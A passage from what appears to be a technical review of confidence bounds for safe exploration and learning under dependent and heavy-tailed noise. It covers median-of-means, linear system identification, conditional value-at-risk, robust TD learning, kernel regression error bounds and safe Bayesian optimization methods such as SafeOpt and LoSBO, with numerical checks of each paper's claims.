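| Median-of-means with gaps, exact binomial | $0.64\sigma$ | $\sigma$, $v$, $\beta(d)$ |
| Catoni's estimator on group averages | $0.29\sigma$ | $\sigma$, $v$, $\beta(d)$ |

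All four bounds are for one setting, measured a number of times that the analyst fixes in advance.

### Groups without gaps

Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, group consecutive readings and discard none. They also assume less about the noise, requiring only that the readings share one distribution with a finite moment of some order $r > 1$, so the variance may be infinite. Their α-mixing coefficient $\alpha(d)$ is the largest difference between the probability that a past event and an event at least $d$ runs later both happen and the product of their separate probabilities. α-mixing is the weakest of the usual mixing conditions. The main theorem requires $\alpha(d)$ to fall at least as fast as some power of $1/d$.

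The proof marks each group whose average is off by a tolerance $w$ or more. The marks form a sequence of zeros and ones that inherits the mixing of the readings, and an inequality due to Rio takes the place of Hoeffding's. Let $\Delta$ be 1/2 minus an upper bound on the probability that a single group is marked. If the groups are long enough to make $\Delta$ positive, then for every integer $q$ from 2 to $2\Delta k/7$,

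$$\mathbb{P}(|\text{median}-\mu|\ge w) \le 4\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta k}{7q}\ln\left(1+\frac{2\Delta k}{7(k+q)}\right)\right)+\frac{28}{\Delta}\,\alpha(qm).$$

$q$ acts as a gap only in the proof. For a fixed tolerance and group length, the failure probability falls roughly like $n^{-a}$ if $\alpha(d)$ falls like $d^{-a}$ with $a > 1$. If $\alpha(d)$ falls geometrically, the failure probability is of order $\kappa^{\sqrt n}$ for some $\kappa$ below 1. The theorem still holds if an adversary replaces all the readings in $n_o$ groups, but $\Delta$ shrinks by $n_o/k$.

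The constants are too large for the camera example. There $\alpha(d) = \rho^d/4$, and even with $\Delta$ at its upper limit of 1/2, the right side stays above 0.001 until $n$ exceeds 90,000. With fewer runs, the theorem gives no bound on the error at this confidence. For sampling heaps of ore or cement, where the groups really are far apart, Lovas and Tukora recommend a simpler bound based on Chebyshev's inequality when the number of groups is moderate. For a failure probability of 5 percent and $\Delta = 1/4$, it needs 160 groups if the dependence between groups is weak enough, while the exponential bound needs more than 4,000. But the number of groups the simpler bound requires is proportional to $1/\delta$, and it is at least 4,000 when $\delta = 0.001$.

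The paper contains no experiments. Lovas and Tukora checked many of their arguments with the proof assistant Lean, but not the probabilistic part of the single-group bound that the main theorem depends on. Their guarantee holds for a fixed sample size. A version for regression assumes the inputs are random draws from one distribution, so it does not cover a learner that chooses settings in response to earlier noise.

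Noise can have rapidly decaying correlations and still not be α-mixing. Suppose each run's noise is half the previous run's noise plus a coin toss coded as 0 or 1. The correlation halves with every run, but the binary digits of the current value encode all the earlier tosses, so the distant past never becomes independent of the future. Lovas and Tukora mention this kind of process as a limitation of their approach. Once the noise is centered at zero, the Chebyshev bound for the ordinary sample mean still applies, because it depends only on the covariances.

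### Learning a linear system from one trajectory

Dependence can also arise in the system being measured when the noise itself is independent. A drone's position and speed at one moment depend on their values a moment earlier, so a gust affects many later readings. Yang and Shin (2026), in *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study the model

$$z_t = \Theta z_{t-1} + \Psi\xi_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the state, $\xi_t$ is the noise, and the matrices $\Theta$ and $\Psi$ are unknown. They estimate $\Theta$ by ordinary least squares from a single trajectory of $T$ steps. The noise vectors are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and a finite moment of order $p > 2$, which is slightly more than a finite variance. The system must be exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of each disturbance dies out geometrically, and the noise must excite every direction of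 the state.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for large enough $T$, the error is of order $T^{-1/2+1/p}$ up to logarithms, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ under sub-Gaussian noise. Halving the error bound takes 4 times as much data under sub-Gaussian noise, 16 times as much at $p = 4$, and about four trillion times as much at $p = 2.1$. The leading term also grows like $(1/\delta)^{1/p}$ instead of a power of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

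The proof uses stability to show that, up to a negligible remainder, each state depends only on the last $h$ noise vectors, where $h$ grows like $\ln T$. Yang and Shin stack $h$ consecutive noise vectors into one long vector. Stacks that lie $h$ steps apart share no noise and are exactly independent, so no mixing coefficient enters the failure probability. They then bound the probability of very large stacks with Markov's inequality and apply a standard concentration inequality to the rest.

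The slow rate is probably due to the proof. In simulations with Student's $t$ and Pareto noise at $p = 2.1$, the 99th percentile of the error fell like $T^{-0.43}$ and $T^{-0.46}$, whereas the theorem guarantees only $T^{-0.024}$. Each percentile came from 200 trajectories, so it depends on the worst two or three. But a short calculation for a one-dimensional state supports the faster rate. The estimation error is then

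$$\frac{\sum_t z_{t-1}\,\Psi\xi_t}{\sum_t z_{t-1}^2}.$$

The terms in the numerator are uncorrelated and have finite variance, so by Chebyshev's inequality their sum is of order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$. The denominator grows in proportion to $T$. For a fixed $\delta$ and large $T$, the error is therefore of order $T^{-1/2}$.

The minimum sample size is a more serious obstacle to using the theorem for safety. For a one-dimensional system in which disturbances halve at every step, with $\Psi = 1$, $p = 4$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the explicit conditions in the proof require more than $10^{21}$ time steps.

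The assumption of independent noise is also essential. If $\Theta = 0.5$ and the noise is autoregressive with correlation 0.5, least squares converges to 0.8, because each noise term is correlated with the preceding state. A longer trajectory only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong value. Yang and Shin allow control inputs, but the experimenter must draw them at random, independently of everything that came before. The bound holds for one trajectory length $T$, not for all lengths simultaneously.

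### The average of the worst outcomes

A safety limit often concerns bad outcomes more than average ones. The conditional value-at-risk of a loss $L$ is its average over the worst fraction $s$ of cases, for example the worst 5 percent of flights. One can write it as

$$\min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big]\right\},$$

and the usual estimate replaces the expectation with an average over the data. Heavy tails matter more here than for the mean, because a single extreme loss enters the average with weight $1/(sn)$ instead of $1/n$.

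Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study this estimate for nonnegative losses with a moment bound of order $1+\varepsilon$. They assume β-mixing data with coefficients that fall at least as fast as $e^{-c_1 d^\gamma}$, up to a constant factor. Their theorem bounds the error for all candidate decision rules in a class at once. The error is of order

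$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{D\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n/\ln n}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

where $D$ measures the complexity of the class. Compared with independent data, dependence reduces the effective sample size by a factor of $\ln n$, and they give a lower bound according to which no method can avoid this loss. The failure probability is $\delta$ plus an unspecified negative power of $n$.

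However, the logarithmic dependence on $\delta$ can't be right for this estimate. In the version for independent data, with $s = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 1/2$, a moment bound of 1, 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.001$, the theorem implies that the estimate exceeds the true value by more than 7.9 with probability at most 0.001. A loss that is 6,300 with probability two in a million and zero otherwise satisfies the moment bound, and its true conditional value-at-risk is about 0.25. But with probability 0.002, twice the permitted rate, at least one run has a loss of 6,300, which raises the estimate to 126 or more. Independent data satisfy every mixing condition, so the same construction contradicts the version for dependent data once $n$ is large.

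The error in this example makes a safe setting look dangerous. The opposite error is harder to produce, because no single nonnegative loss can pull the average down by much, so a bound on that error alone could still have the stated form. But a learner that compares options can be misled by either error. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case where one of two options is strictly better, yet the probability that changing a single observation can reverse the choice falls only like a power of $n$.

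They also propose a median-of-means estimate with truncation, which tolerates a fraction of corrupted readings, but their guarantee for it does not allow for dependence. Lovas and Tukora cover both problems together. For each $c$, they average the excess $\max(L-c,0)$ within each group and take the median of these averages, then minimize over $c$. Their bound has the large constants described above, and they concede that its accuracy rates are not optimal. Both papers assume a fixed number of readings from a process whose distribution does not depend on the learner's choices.

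### Value estimates from corrupted rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system collects rewards as it moves through a sequence of states. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a state, which is the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study this method when an adversary replaces each reward with probability $c$. They prove that for any $c$ above zero, the adversary can make the standard algorithm converge to any estimate it chooses.

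Their remedy includes a version of median-of-means for data from a Markov chain. It keeps only every $\tau$-th reading, where $\tau$ is the mixing time multiplied by $\log_2(6N/\delta)$ for $N$ readings, then groups the remaining readings and takes the median of the group averages. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{N}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}},$$

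multiplied by the scale of the rewards. The rewards need only a finite variance, but the heavy-tailed part is drawn afresh at each step, given the state. What carries over is the state's mean reward, which is bounded. The camera that repeats a wild error is a harder case.

Thinning the data this way wastes more of it than leaving gaps between groups, and the constants are again large. With the camera noise's mixing time of 14 steps and $\delta = 0.001$, the theorem applies only with about four million readings or more, even if nobody corrupts the data.

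The full algorithm, Robust-TD, uses these medians in place of single rewards and resets an estimate to zero if it is implausibly large. After $T$ steps, its mean squared error is of order $1/T$, up to logarithms, plus a term proportional to $c$. The first term matches the known rate for uncorrupted rewards, and a lower bound shows that no method can remove the second. But a safety check requires a stronger guarantee than a bound on the mean squared error. Converting the bound into a probability statement with Markov's inequality brings back a factor of $1/\delta$.

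Maity and Mitra evaluate a fixed policy, a rule that maps each state to an action and does not change in response to the rewards. The analyst must know the mixing time and the corruption rate in advance, and must fix $T$ to set the step size.

### When the learner chooses the next run

Safe exploration needs bounds that hold under both adaptive choices and repeated checks. One can build such a bound by combining Khaleghi's method of using one reading per block of $d$ with methods for independent heavy-tailed noise. If the noise doesn't depend on the settings, any bound that allows adaptive choices under independent heavy-tailed noise applies, with $n/d$ readings in place of $n$ and an extra failure probability of at most $\beta(d)$ per reading used. The learner must choose the settings for those readings based only on earlier readings it has used. For a campaign of unlimited length, $d$ must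 grow slowly so that the extra failure probabilities have a finite sum.

This is practical for a single setting. In the camera example, keeping one reading in 117 leaves 86 of the 10,000, and Catoni's estimator gives a half-width of $0.48\sigma$ for one look at the data. A Catoni-style confidence sequence would allow a check after each kept reading, but the interval would be wider. Extending the guarantee to untried settings requires a regression bound, and the Huber bound of Wang and colleagues was too wide to be useful even with 18,000 independent readings. Collecting that many by keeping one reading in 117 would take about two million runs.

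## How large can the error be when estimating an unknown function?

The linear bounds can guarantee an untried setting's safety only if the constraint value is a linear function of known features. A drone's swing rarely depends on its controller gains so simply. Kernel regression assumes only that similar settings give similar values and that the function isn't too irregular. The error then comes from noise in the readings and from regions the learner has not explored, and the width of the bound depends greatly on whether the analyst treats these two sources separately.

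### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. A common choice for one-dimensional inputs is the squared exponential kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/\ell^2}$, which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and is nearly 0 when they are several lengthscales $\ell$ apart. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of bumps $\sum_i a_i k(\cdot,x_i)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)$. With the squared exponential kernel, one bump of height 1 has norm 1, and the sum of four such bumps far apart has norm about 2.

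The RKHS norm bound is a number $B$ with $\|f\| \le B$ for the true function $f$. It limits how often and how sharply $f$ can rise and fall, and also how large $f$ can be, because $|f(x)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$.

Given readings $y_i = f(x_i) + \eta_i$, kernel ridge regression picks the function $g$ that minimizes $\sum_i (g(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \lambda\|g\|^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the $n$ inputs, and $k_n(x)$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and $x$. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings:

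$$\mu_n(x) = h(x)^\top y, \qquad h(x) = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(x).$$

The same formula gives the posterior mean in a Gaussian-process model, where $f$ is a random function with covariance $k$ and the noise is independent and normal with variance $\lambda$. That model also has a posterior variance,

$$s_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(x),$$

which depends on the inputs but not on the readings. The guarantees below use $s_n$ only as a measure of how well the inputs cover $x$, and they treat $f$ as fixed. Membership of the RKHS is also a stronger assumption than the Gaussian-process model makes. As *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) points out, the RKHS is usually small compared with the range of functions that the process can produce.

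### The usual bound

The kernel version of the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues multiplies the posterior standard deviation by a single factor. For conditionally sub-Gaussian noise with scale $\sigma$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ and all $x$,

$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)| \le \left(B + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K/\lambda)+2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)s_n(x).$$

The learner may choose each input based on earlier readings, but allowing this adds a log-determinant term to the error bound. The term's largest possible value after $n$ runs is the maximal information gain $\gamma_n$, which grows only logarithmically for linear functions but can grow like a power of $n$ for rougher kernels.

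The factor multiplies $s_n(x)$ everywhere, even where noise can hardly affect the estimate. Suppose the drone has flown once at $x = 0$ and once at $x = 1$, with $\ell = 1$, $B = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$. At $x = 2$ the half-width is 5.3, of which 4.4 is meant to account for noise. But the estimate there is $-0.13$ times the first reading plus $0.41$ times the second, so noise of scale 0.1 can't move it by anywhere near 4.4.

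### Splitting the error

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two sources of error separately. Since the estimate is linear in the readings,

$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)| \le B\,\tilde s_n(x) + |h(x)^\top\eta|, \qquad \tilde s_n^2(x) = s_n^2(x)-\lambda\|h(x)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the largest error that could remain with noise-free readings for any function with norm at most $B$. The second is a weighted sum of noise terms, so the concentration inequalities for means apply to it. The next table gives the resulting noise term for a single input and a fixed number of runs, with $L = \ln(2/\delta)$ and independent noise. Here $\|h\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector and $\|h\|_\infty$ is its largest weight in absolute value.

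| Noise | Limit on $\lvert h^\top\eta\rvert$ |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2L}\,\|h\|_2$ |
| Never larger than $b$, standard deviation at most $\sigma$ | the smaller of $b\sqrt{2L}\,\|h\|_2$ and $\sigma\sqrt{2L}\,\|h\|_2+\tfrac23 Lb\,\|h\|_\infty$ |
| Sub-exponential with parameters $\nu$ and $\alpha$ | the larger of $\nu\sqrt{2L}\,\|h\|_2$ and $2L\alpha\,\|h\|_\infty$ |
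| Variance at most $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma\|h\|_2/\sqrt\delta$ |

Sub-exponential noise satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, with $\nu$ as the scale, only for $|\lambda'| < 1/\alpha$ in the exponential moment $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda'\eta}]$, so its tails may be exponential. In the middle two rows, the terms that account for extreme values involve only the largest weight. When many runs lie near $x$, the weight is spread among them and these terms are small. The last row is Chebyshev's inequality, which gives the factor of $1/\sqrt\delta$.

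### From one input to all of them

A safe learner compares many settings, so it needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. In the usual bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the noise from $x$, which makes it hold everywhere but also makes it wide. Teutsch and colleagues instead place a grid over the inputs, a method they take from *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*. The covering number $Z$ is the smallest number of grid points that leaves no input farther than $\zeta$ from the grid. A union bound over grid points and numbers of runs replaces $\sqrt{2L}$ with

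$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4\pi_nZ}{\delta}}, \qquad \pi_n = \frac{\pi^2n^2}{6}.$$

Because the kernel is continuous, the error can't change much between neighbouring grid points, and a small correction accounts for this change. The half-widths in the example with two flights are as follows.

| Bound | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual bound, all inputs and all $n$ | 2.00 | 5.34 |
| Split bound, all inputs from 0 to 2 and all $n$ | 0.93 | 1.24 |
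| Split bound, this input only, $n = 2$ only | 0.65 | 1.09 |

One step of the proof needs a repair because it assumes that the singular values of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ are at most 1. In general they can be as large as $1/\lambda$, so for $\lambda$ below 1, part of the correction must grow by that factor. A finer grid can offset this increase. In a one-dimensional experiment from the paper with 1,000 readings and $\lambda = 0.01$, a grid about four times finer is enough, and it widens the noise term by less than 2 percent.

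Under sub-Gaussian noise, a large grid adds little to the margin because the number of grid points $Z$ appears only inside a logarithm. With a variance bound alone, each grid point gets a failure probability of only $\delta/Z$, so the Chebyshev margin grows like $\sqrt Z$, as it did for a union bound over many candidates. For a single number of runs and $\delta = 0.001$, going from one grid point to a thousand raises the sub-Gaussian factor from 4.1 to 5.5 and the Chebyshev factor from 45 to 1,414.

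A finer grid doesn't solve this. The correction between grid points contains the same factor, so in the theorem as stated, for a Lipschitz kernel, refining the grid makes the correction level off in one dimension and grow in higher dimensions. Teutsch and colleagues suggest using the bound that holds for one input at a time instead, but that weakens the safety guarantee.

### Truncation and its price

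Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, keep the logarithm by setting every reading larger than a threshold to zero. The remaining readings are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. Suppose the mean square of each reading, given the past, is at most $u^2$. The threshold for run $i$ is $b_i = u\,i^{1/4}$. The half-width is the usual one with $\sigma$ replaced by $3b_n$, and it holds for inputs that the learner chooses from past readings. (With only a moment of order $1+\varepsilon$, the exponent 1/4 becomes $1/(2(1+\varepsilon))$.)

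The number $u$ describes the readings, which include the function's own values as well as the noise, so choosing $u$ requires a limit on $|f|$. For a kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$, the norm bound gives $|f| \le B$, so we can take $u^2 = B^2+\sigma^2$. With $B = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $u$ is about fifty times the noise scale.

The growing threshold also makes the interval wider and slower to shrink. After 10,000 runs at one setting, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the half-width is about $1.44u + 0.01B$, compared with $0.039\sigma$ for Catoni's estimator. Halving it takes 16 times as many runs instead of 4. The rate is slow because the proof uses only the range of the truncated readings. For a single setting, the random error is then of order $b/\sqrt n$ and the bias of order $u^2/b$, and choosing $b$ to balance them leaves an error of order $n^{-1/4}$.

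This loss also affects regret. With a variance bound, Chowdhury and Gopalan prove regret of order $T^{3/4}$ for the squared exponential kernel, up to logarithms, although their lower bound is only of order $\sqrt T$. They close the gap with a second algorithm that approximates the kernel with a finite set of features. It truncates each reading after multiplying it by its weight in a given feature direction, so a large reading can be kept if it has little influence. This algorithm had lower regret than the first throughout their experiments on simulated data, share prices and light sensors. Their confidence widths matched the theory only in order of magnitude, so these results don't test the guarantee.

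Teutsch and colleagues combine the original truncation with their split. This removes the log-determinant, but the factor $b_n$ remains. Their own inequality for bounded noise would do better when the inputs are fixed in advance. If one threshold $b$ applies to all readings, the noise term at one input is at most

$$u\sqrt{2L}\,\|h\|_2+\tfrac43Lb\,\|h\|_\infty+\frac{u^2}{b}\|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and the last term limits the bias. With the best $b$, this comes to about $0.10u$ for the 10,000 runs above. It works because the variance limits most of the random error, so the threshold can be much higher. A limit on the function is still necessary.

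### Noise with a known covariance bound

All the bounds so far assume noise that is independent or at least unpredictable from the past. In their Proposition 3.3, Teutsch and colleagues allow correlated noise if the analyst knows a matrix $C$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{a^\top\eta}\big] \le e^{a^\top Ca/2} \quad\text{for every vector } a.$$

For jointly normal noise, $C$ is the covariance matrix, and independent noise corresponds to $C = \sigma^2I$. The main term of the noise bound changes only in that $\sqrt{h^\top Ch}$ replaces $\sigma\|h\|_2$.

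Suppose the errors of the two flights at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ have correlation 0.8, so that

$$C = 0.01\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x = 0.5$ both weights are 0.57, so the contributions of a shared error add, and the noise term rises from 0.31 to 0.42, a factor of $\sqrt{1.8}$. At $x = 2$ the weights are $-0.13$ and $0.41$, so a shared error partly cancels and the noise term falls from 0.17 to 0.12. Correlation can therefore widen or narrow the bound, depending on the input, which a single variance inflation factor for the whole experiment would not capture.

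Proposition 3.3 does not require the noise correlation to fade, so unlike the mixing bounds, it also covers an offset shared by all runs. With such an offset, however, $\sqrt{h^\top Ch}$ levels off at $\sigma\sqrt\rho$ as runs are repeated at one setting.

$C$ is hard to know, but any larger matrix is also valid, where "larger" means that $a^\top Ca$ doesn't decrease for any $a$. For normal autoregressive noise with correlation 0.9, the analyst could use $19\sigma^2I$, which makes the noise term 4.4 times as wide as for independent noise everywhere, even where the errors would cancel. If the noise isn't normal, knowing the correlations isn't enough to choose $C$, because the condition limits the tails of every weighted sum of the errors. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and gives a noise term of $\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma h/\delta}$ at one input.

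### How wide the bounds are in experiments

Teutsch and colleagues first compared the total size of the uncertainty region, measured as the integral of its half-width over all inputs. They drew up to 1,000 inputs at random from $[0,10]^d$ for $d = 1, 2, 3$, and repeated this 100 times. The noise was bounded by 0.01, 0.1 or 1, with a standard deviation one-fifth of the bound. They set $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.001$.

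The split bound gave a smaller region than the usual bound in every case, and its relative advantage grew with the dimension. With few readings, a 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5 percent better than the split bound, but its noise factor grows like $\sqrt n$ and it soon became worse. For a linear kernel, the split bound for sub-Gaussian noise was only about as good as the usual one.

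Part of the advantage may come from how Teutsch and colleagues write the usual bound. Their formula has twice the log-determinant, which can inflate the noise term by up to 41 percent, a factor of $\sqrt2$. If they used this formula in the experiments, the true advantage is smaller than they report, though that factor is too small to explain all of the advantage in the example with two flights.

The second test was a control problem from *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025), which derives worst-case bounds without probabilities. From state $x$, the next state is $0.5x+u-1+f(x)$, where the controller chooses $u$ between −2.05 and 2.05 without being given $f(x) = e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. The next state must be at least $0.05x$. At each of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2, the controller succeeds if some $u$ meets this requirement for every value of $f(x)$ within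 the error bound. The usual bound had the lowest success rate. Fiedler and colleagues' bound had the highest with few readings, by up to 1.1 percent. With more readings, the split bound had the highest, and its control cost was close to that achievable if $f$ were fully known.

However, the experiment uses $B = 1$, while the true norm is about 2.0 or more. The peaks and troughs of $f$ are 0.31 apart and the kernel's lengthscale is 0.07, so the values of $f$ at these points are almost uncorrelated under the kernel. The squared norm is therefore at least about the sum of their squared heights.

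The value of $B$ strongly affects the success rate. Even with the largest $u$, the controller needs $f(x) \ge -1.05-0.45x$. Before any readings, $B = 1$ guarantees this for every $x$ above −0.11, about half of the test states, while $B = 2$ would guarantee it for none of them. The function happens to stay between −1 and 1, so the initial conclusions drawn with $B = 1$ are correct, but the theorem doesn't justify them. The comparison between bounds is still informative because they all used the same $B$.

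The third test repeated the control problem with centred chi-squared noise, whose standard deviation was only 0.014. The sub-exponential bound produced a region more than a hundred times smaller than Chowdhury and Gopalan's and more than ten times smaller than the truncated split bound's. The controller succeeded at 71.6 percent of the states after 1,000 readings with the sub-exponential bound. Its success rate fell to zero after 50 readings with the truncated split bound, and it never succeeded with Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound or the Chebyshev bound. The truncated bounds did badly mainly because they used $u = 2.01$, which came almost entirely from the assumption $|f| < 2$.

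Chi-squared noise has exponential tails, so all its moments are finite. The test therefore shows how much an analyst gains by knowing that the tails are exponential, but it doesn't show that any of these bounds is usable when only the variance is finite.

### When earlier readings determine the inputs

Teutsch and colleagues state in a footnote that they treat the inputs as deterministic. They extend the theorem to conditionally sub-Gaussian noise but keep this assumption about the inputs. A safe explorer violates it, because its readings determine which settings it may try next.

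The proof requires weights that don't depend on the noise. This fails when a learner chooses inputs based on earlier readings, because the weight of the first reading depends on all the inputs, including later ones. Suppose the learner repeats a setting after a disappointing reading and moves on after a good one. Repeating the setting averages out noise that made the first reading too low, but noise that made it too high keeps its full weight. $h^\top\eta$ is then no longer a sum with constant coefficients, even if the noise terms are independent and normal.

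A cleverer proof can't remove this problem for every kernel. If the split bound held for adaptively chosen inputs, the error would always be at most $(B+\beta\sigma/\sqrt\lambda)\,s_n(x)$ with a $\beta$ that grows only like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because $\sqrt\lambda\,\|h\|_2 \le s_n(x)$. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, had asked whether such a slowly growing factor was possible and expected that it was. But Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, construct a counterexample with independent normal noise. Their kernel is the sum of a linear and a periodic one. A rule that chooses inputs from past readings makes the error at a point fixed in advance exceed a constant multiple of

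$$\left(B+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\gamma_n}\right)s_n(x)$$

with probability at least 6/11. For this kernel $\gamma_n$ grows like a power of $n$, so the usual bound is already the best possible up to a constant. The question remains open for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, which are the ones engineers mostly use. For those, no proof shows that the split bound is safe under adaptive choices, and no example shows that it fails.

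A learner whose choice of each input can depend on all earlier readings should therefore use a bound that allows this, such as the usual one or those in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024). To benefit from the split bound, the learner has to restrict how it collects data.

One way is to work in batches. The learner fixes all the settings in a batch before it sees any of the batch's readings, and computes the bound from that batch alone. It can still choose the most uncertain settings, because $s_n(x)$ doesn't depend on the readings. However, it must wait until the batch ends before using the readings to update which settings count as safe. Each new bound leaves out the readings from earlier batches, but the learner can intersect the intervals from different batches if they split $\delta$ between them. Hu and Simchi-Levi also mention data thinning, which separates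 the data used for choosing inputs from the data used for the interval, but the method they cite relies on normal noise.

A union bound is another option when the list of candidate settings is short and the noise is independent. We can treat each setting as having its own list of noise values, drawn beforehand and used one per run. The weights then depend only on how many runs each setting has had. There are about $5\times10^{41}$ ways to divide up to 1,000 runs among twenty settings, but the logarithm of that number is only 96. At $\delta = 0.001$, covering them all raises the factor on $\sigma\|h\|_2$ from 5.9 to 14.6. This makes the noise term about 2.5 times as wide, but it remains small wherever the weights are small.

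Neither method works unchanged when noise carries over from one run to the next. In the earlier example of the engineer who used a candidate setting only after positive readings, the estimate settled 0.5 too high. Knowing $C$ would not have helped, because when the correlation fades geometrically, the noise term in Proposition 3.3 shrinks towards zero while that bias stays. A learner that works in batches would have to leave gaps between them long enough for the old noise to die out.

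## Can a learner explore without crossing a safety limit under heavy-tailed noise?

The kernel bounds of the previous section multiply the posterior standard deviation $s_n(x)$ by a factor derived from a proof. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used a heuristic factor instead, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This choice loses the safety guarantee even when the noise is normal and independent. A proven factor restores it, but only for sub-Gaussian noise. For heavier tails, a learner can either limit the size of each error or estimate the constraints once, in a separate exploration phase.

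### What a constant factor costs

Most SafeOpt proofs scale the confidence intervals by a factor from Chowdhury and Gopalan. That factor contains the maximal information gain, which is hard to compute and makes the intervals wide, so practitioners use a constant instead. To test this shortcut, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with RKHS norm 10, simulated 10,000 data sets for each, and computed intervals of two posterior standard deviations. On average, the function fell outside its interval at one or more points in 27 percent of the data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the intervals must have failed almost every time for some functions and hardly ever for many others.

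Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the algorithm but replaces the constant with the log-determinant factor from the previous section, which follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. This factor is easy to evaluate because it depends on the actual kernel matrix instead of the maximal information gain, though machine-learning researchers have rarely used it. The table shows how often a campaign of 20 runs went wrong, based on 10,000 campaigns per function, with $\delta = 0.01$ for the proven factor. Final performance is the height of the chosen setting above the safety limit, as a share of the greatest possible height.

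| Version | Campaigns with a violation | Same, worst function | Never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven factor, $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven factor, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven factor, $B = 20$ (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

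The theorem guarantees a violation rate of at most 1 percent for each function separately, which matters because an engineer has only one function. With $B = 2.5$, the average rate across the hundred functions was below 1 percent, but the rate for the worst function was 13 percent.

An overly cautious $B$ does not solve the problem either. When $B$ was twice the correct value, two-thirds of the campaigns never started. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper bound on the RKHS norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. The numerical methods they review give only lower bounds and require exact function values.

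An engineer who can tolerate some violations could accept a weaker guarantee. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on a conformal method that keeps the share of unsafe runs at or below a chosen rate. The method becomes more cautious after too many violations, so it has to be able to detect them.

### Safety from two physical limits

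LoSBO, the second remedy, takes the safety decision away from the regression. It needs a known limit $E$ on the size of the noise and a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the constraint value can change between settings. After a reading $y_t$ at setting $x_t$, LoSBO adds every setting $x$ with

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge 0$$

to the safe set, where $d$ is the distance between settings. The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and the value at $x$ can be lower by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$, so $x$ is safe. If both limits are correct, this holds with certainty. The regression still decides which safe setting to try next, but a badly chosen factor can now only slow the search.

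This argument does not require independent noise, so errors may carry over from run to run or share an offset. In the earlier example, an engineer used a candidate setting only after positive readings. The candidate's true value was −0.3 and the noise was +1 or −1, so no reading could exceed 0.7. With $E = 1$, the left side of the rule never exceeds $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$ at the candidate itself, however many readings the engineer collects.

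The drawback of LoSBO is that it never averages readings and uses only the most favourable one at each setting. This works well when the noise often comes close to its limit. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the best of 19 readings at one setting gives a lower bound that is on average 0.01 below the true value. If the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.01 but the limit is still 0.1, the best of 20 readings leaves a gap of about 0.08.

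In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues set $E$ to twice the actual noise limit. Every setting that LoSBO adds then has a true value at least as large as the noise limit, so each individual reading also meets the safety limit. This prevents false alarms when a single bad reading would trigger an emergency stop.

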